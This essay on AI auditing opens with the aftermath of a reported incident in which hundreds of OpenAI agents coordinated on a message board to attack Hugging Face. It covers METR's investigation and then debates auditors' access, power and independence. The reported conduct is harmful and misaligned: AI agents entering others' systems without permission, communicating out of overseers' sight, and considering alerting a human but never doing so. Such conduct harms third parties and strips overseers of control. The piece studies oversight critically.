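The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* lists 23 questions from Democrats in the House of Representatives, a demand from 15 states that OpenAI preserve evidence, and a broader inquiry by 42 attorneys general. Some of this pressure predates the August report. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the report, on 9 September, but his *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026) gives press coverage as the prompt.

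The investigators' clearest route to a forum was a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, where METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written and spoken evidence. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the attack, similar incidents across the industry, and ways to anticipate future ones. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The senators could therefore question the investigators' organisation but not the head of the company it had investigated, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense requires the investigated party to answer the forum's questions.

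Details also changed before they reached the senators. Another witness, Daniel Kokotajlo, told them that the group that attacked Hugging Face was "about a thousand strong" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The investigators' figures were about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The difference is harmless here, but a court would want the right number.

Hawley argued at the hearing that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. The day before, the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI calls the case meritless. These accounts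 do not show that any public body had imposed a penalty by then, and California's SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident.

### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics deny that it was. They point out that OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing credits, could redact the report, and can decide whether to invite anyone next time. They would prefer something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without the airline's consent. The investigators concede part of this. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this risk affected their judgement when drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

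Others note that OpenAI extended the access twice when it could have held the investigators to two days. It eventually handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including data that showed how incomplete its earlier selection had been. METR took no payment. The report also contains much that embarrasses OpenAI. For example, a search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

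The critics have a stronger case against the investigation's scope than against its findings. OpenAI would hardly have let this report through if it had wanted a flattering one, and the redactions did limited damage to the findings. The agreed scope did more damage because it prevented investigators from asking whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. TechSpot later cited a Reuters report that unauthorised agent communications had turned up on more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Investigators free to choose their own questions might have found some of them in August.

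The money is a smaller problem and easier to fix. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably have paid for its own computing.

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is better in at least one respect. It lets METR look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI's date limits largely prevented. Anthropic has also shown that it can still rerun the model behind the most serious case, so METR could repeat those experiments if Anthropic let it. METR's list of updates from November doesn't include a report on these incidents, although the list isn't complete.

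## Whether auditors lack information or power

The investigators who visited OpenAI couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, and nobody had a duty to act on what they found. People who want better audits disagree about which obstacle matters more. Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier work that calls insufficient access the main weakness of algorithm auditing. *Outsider Oversight* concludes that audits are unlikely to achieve accountability without a sustained effort to design institutions around them.

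The case for blaming missing information has four premises:

1. Audits have little effect.
2. Auditors lack information.
3. Audits have little effect because auditors lack information.
4. Giving auditors the information would make audits more effective.

Even if missing information weakens audits, supplying it might not help much, because a company that can ignore a poorly proved finding may be able to ignore it even with better proof.

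### What auditors complain about

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on or around AI audits, received 152 replies to a survey, and interviewed 10 leading practitioners. Of the survey respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit, and 43 of these said which of their needs went unmet.

| Unmet need | Share of auditors | Kind of need |
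|---|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 65% | Enforcement |
| Ability to require changes before release | 53% | Enforcement |
| Ability to require changes to engineering practices | 51% | Enforcement |
| Reports of harm after release | 42% | Information |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% | Information |
| Ability to publish an audit report | 37% | Freedom to report |
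| Ability to create an internal audit report | 37% | Freedom to report |
| Contact with people who use the system or are subject to it | 35% | Information |
| The system's technical inputs | 35% | Information |
| Contact with people who build or run the system | 23% | Information |

Auditors complained most often about enforcement, but the table slightly overstates the lead of these complaints. With 43 answers, each figure could easily be 15 points too high or too low. The list also splits information into five kinds, so the share of auditors who lacked at least one of them could be well above 42%.

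Auditors' need for information depended heavily on who they worked for. None of the companies' own auditors said they lacked necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of outsiders under contract and 50% of outsiders without one. The groups were small, with at most 16 people in each.

Interviews give a better idea of what information was missing. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues spoke to 35 practitioners in North America and Europe. One, from a civil society group, wanted a way to force companies to hand over data, and said companies usually let in people willing to say nice things about the technology. A government auditor who had data said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. A journalist warned that inside access could be "a trap" because it gives only a partial view, and preferred to study the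 outputs that affect people.

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 17 people, conducted between July 2023 and January 2024, about audits of hiring tools in New York City. The city's law puts duties on employers but not on the vendors that often hold the data, so auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate, sometimes despite non-disclosure agreements. One auditor's client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were men and half were women. Another auditor said the sampling rules were so loose that a dishonest auditor could have picked records that gave excellent results.

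Money and time were a separate difficulty. The auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to undergo an audit as their two biggest barriers. Two of the New York interviewees said that helping companies prepare for audits and new laws paid better than the audits themselves. The 10 experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) described tension between the time an evaluation needs and companies' wish to release models quickly.

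Some auditors also lacked standing, meaning that others might not accept their right to judge. The experts in *Audit Cards* said that people assess evaluators mostly by reputation and impressions of their work. In New York, interviewees disagreed about who counted as an auditor, and some employers had another of their own departments do the audit.

The complaint about enforcement is the simplest. In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors said they had recommended changes that the auditee didn't make.

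#### What these answers can't show

The 80% figure doesn't show how often companies ignore auditors, because it would include an auditor whose clients accepted 99 recommendations and rejected one.

Auditors also may not know why a company turned them down. If its engineers found the evidence weak, the auditors might blame a lack of power when better information would have persuaded the engineers. A company's own auditors may also mistakenly believe they have everything they need because they don't know what is missing, as Anthropic's staff did when they first searched for hacking incidents.

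The samples are small and mostly American or European, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through professional contacts. The samples probably leave out people who quit auditing because nobody would give them access. Auditors also have an interest in the answer. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked a law requiring audits as their top regulatory priority, and such a law would bring them work. Most of these interviews took place before frontier developers began letting assessors work on their premises, and assessors with that access might now report different problems.

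### Comparing auditors with different amounts of each

Comparing what different auditors achieve is a better test of the claim. Birhane and colleagues did this for academia and six other fields, and found that, overall, audits seldom lead to concrete changes. This supports the premise that audits have little effect, although the influence of an academic audit may become clear only years later, and researchers cannot count faults that companies fix quietly.

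| Auditor | Inside information | Means of getting a response | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | Extensive | Persuasion | May struggle to get managers to act, and risk retaliation |
| Hired consultancy | Whatever the contract allows | Persuasion | Mostly unclear or undisclosed |
| Academics | Usually little | Publication | Often unclear, with some well-known exceptions |
| Journalists | Usually little | A large audience | The most documented change of any group |
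| UK data protection regulator | Can inspect documents and interview staff | Fines and orders | £12.7 million fine for TikTok over its use of children's data |

Birhane and colleagues found that audits by journalists broadly achieved more than audits by companies' own staff. They credit audits by two news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup, with helping to bring about new regulation, a legal settlement that restricted how Facebook targeted housing adverts, and the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Since companies' staff have more access to information than journalists do, this suggests that missing information is not the main obstacle.

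The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other groups. ProPublica and The Markup are among the most successful outlets doing this work, whereas the academic sample included hundreds of ordinary conference papers. Journalists can also choose systems they already suspect of harming people. They still need information, and ProPublica's audit of COMPAS relied on a public records law to get it.

HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its assessments, decided what the audit would cover, and put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Critics said that HireVue misrepresented the results. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced that it would change its practices, including dropping facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The consultancy had more inside information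 than the privacy group, but the complaint exposed HireVue to a possible investigation. One case can't show that the complaint caused the change, and HireVue may have had other reasons to drop a controversial feature.

More information does make audits more effective in some cases. Counts of past decisions revealed the Dutch tax authority's discrimination, and defendants challenging DNA software won access after reviewers had found errors in the code of a similar program. In both cases, a court or public body was already considering a complaint and could use the evidence. New York's hiring law produced new information but required no one to act on a bad result, and it had few visible consequences. The value of extra information therefore seems to depend on whether a court or other body is ready to use it.

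### The auditee's power over the auditor

Those who think auditors mainly lack power point out that the audited company often controls the auditor's income. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". A company can benefit from this control without threatening the auditor, because it can hire someone else next year.

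Making an audit compulsory doesn't remove the problem. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines the EU's rules for auditing large online platforms. A platform chooses its own auditor and drafts the benchmarks it will be judged against. If the auditor thinks the benchmarks need work, it can add comments to a positive conclusion. It can also leave out something it finds too hard to examine, as long as it explains why.

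The rules bar fees that depend on the result and restrict firms that also sell related services to the platform. But late in the drafting, the European Commission added a sentence that allows a platform's financial auditor to do this work too. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a firm such as EY or PwC would lightly publish a negative report on the recommendations of a company whose accounts it also hopes to audit. KPMG's negative conclusions about TikTok, published later that year, show that a large accounting firm will sometimes publish a negative report, but not whether firms are harder on some clients than on others.

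Auditors without a contract don't risk losing a client, but they can face legal threats. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, asked volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them, and about 1,500 did. The group reported that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook, which owned Instagram, disputed this. AlgorithmWatch said that Facebook told it in May 2021 that the project broke its terms of service, and hinted at legal action. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July because it couldn't afford a court case against a company of that size. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

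A legal threat can deter auditors even if the company would lose in court. When Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political adverts, it initially suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission had forced it to. Ojewale and colleagues report that it backtracked after the Commission called this inaccurate. A journalist they interviewed called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single data collection tool "insane".

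Companies can also influence the rules before an audit begins. *Auditing Work* found that vendors lobbied New York for a narrower definition of a hiring tool, and interviewees who knew how the city drafted its law said that large employers did too. If the law doesn't cover a tool, an auditor has no legal role, however much they know about the tool.

### Is information a form of power?

Defenders of wider access can reply that information can give auditors power. A journalist can't fine a company, but a clear public finding can embarrass it and give regulators a case and lawyers evidence. Gender Shades worked this way with only black-box access. In the 2022 survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure, and a well-proved finding can create that pressure.

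Early results can also help auditors get more information. One New York auditor said some clients were "frugal" with their data until the first results showed a possible problem, and then gave full access.

The counterargument is that access to information depends on power. Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees wanted to study companies that could close accounts, raise the price of data or admit only friendly researchers. Companies' own auditors have the best access, but many can't publish what they find. Legal rights help only if someone enforces them. Davis and colleagues note that people struggle to use their access rights under the EU's main privacy law because enforcement is weak.

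Some information is missing because companies didn't want to create it. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that companies avoid testing their systems for discrimination because ignorance seems legally safer. In New York, one auditor had clients who had never collected data on applicants' sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. A right to see these companies' records wouldn't help the auditor unless someone first made the companies collect the data.

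Part of this disagreement is about words. Someone who calls for a legal right of access is asking for the power to make a company disclose information. That is different from the power to make a company change its system, and people can have either one without the other. A vetted researcher under the Digital Services Act can obtain a platform's data but can't order it to alter its feed, while a large customer can often get a vendor to change a product without learning how it works.

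The power to compel disclosure may be enough if the finding is easy to understand and the company could lose customers or face action from regulators. Publicity puts much less pressure on a company when the people affected are job applicants who don't know that software rejected them. In such cases, someone probably needs the power to order a change.

### Five proposed remedies

People who blame a lack of information tend to recommend access rights and legal protection for researchers, while those who blame a lack of power put more weight on who appoints, pays and supervises the auditor. Financial auditors have worked under versions of most of these arrangements for decades, and their record is mixed.

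| Remedy | What it would supply | Evidence from financial and similar auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Information | Necessary, but auditors with full rights have missed huge frauds |
| Safe harbour for researchers | Information, and protection from retaliation | Outsiders have exposed frauds at some legal risk |
| Accreditation | Standing | Weak without supervision |
| An overseer of auditors | Pressure to do careful work | Fairly good |
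| Appointment and payment by a third party | Independence | Good in one experiment on pollution audits |

#### Access rights and safe harbours

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, bears on both remedies. Its auditor, EY, had a legal right to the company's records and approved its accounts for years. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Journalists at the Financial Times, who had no such right, had been publishing evidence of fraud since early 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded in April 2019 by filing a criminal complaint against two of them, which prosecutors later dropped.

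Wirecard's auditor failed to use the access it had, but the case doesn't undermine the argument for access rights, because financial auditors catch many ordinary errors that they could never find from outside. The case does suggest protecting outsiders as well, since they may notice what the official auditor has missed.

A safe harbour would promise researchers that they won't face legal action or lose their accounts if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which is why researchers have called for such protection. Verma and colleagues also found that the law gives independent auditors poor protection against lawsuits. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main hacking law. But the policy doesn't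 stop a company from suing, and a test for discrimination may not count as security research.

A safe harbour would have helped AlgorithmWatch more than it would help the auditor of the hiring tool, because immunity from lawsuits wouldn't give that auditor the cut-off score, which only the retail chain knows.

#### Accreditation and oversight

Accreditation could help customers and courts distinguish serious auditors from people selling certificates. It was unpopular in the 2022 survey, where 75 respondents ranked it last among possible priorities for regulation. One worry is that it would shut out journalists and community groups, which would be a major loss because journalists seem to get more results than anyone else.

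Experience in financial auditing also suggests that a licence achieves little unless someone checks the holder's work. BF Borgers was a registered US audit firm with hundreds of clients. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission banned it, saying that its failures had affected more than 1,500 company filings.

*Auditing Work* recommends an overseer for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the Board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The Board inspects audit firms' work, and the law that created it bans those firms from selling many other services to companies they audit.

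Some evidence suggests that inspection works. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms that the Board could inspect with firms in countries that kept its inspectors out. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is better evidence than most proposals in AI auditing have.

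An overseer of AI auditors would need agreed standards to inspect against, and these are still lacking. Terzis and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, auditors could list every document that a platform refused to provide, and regulators could check over several years whether particular firms consistently play down the same risks. The EU's rules already require platforms to publish their contracts with auditors alongside the audit.

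#### Payment through a third party

Brundage and colleagues recommend moving towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them financially dependent on the companies they audit. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on pollution audits that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

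The result supports the view that power matters, since auditors measured the same kind of thing in both groups and the main difference was whom they had to please. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the effect of payment can't be separated from the effect of the rechecks. The plants also faced a regulator that could close them down, so an honest report could have consequences, and pollution is easier to recheck than misalignment.

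Britain partly restricts online platforms' choice of auditor. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator, Ofcom, can require a report from a "skilled person" it has nominated or approved, so a company cannot simply pick the most lenient auditor. Ofcom expects to use its strongest audit powers only in more serious cases. British financial regulators have used similar reports for years, and the company under review normally pays.

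Independent appointment also requires enough auditors. A separate body chooses the auditors for most English councils and sets their fees, but those auditors had finished only 5 of 467 audits for the previous financial year by the September 2023 deadline. Shortages could be worse for frontier AI, where the skills are rarer and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many experts own shares in the companies that need auditing.
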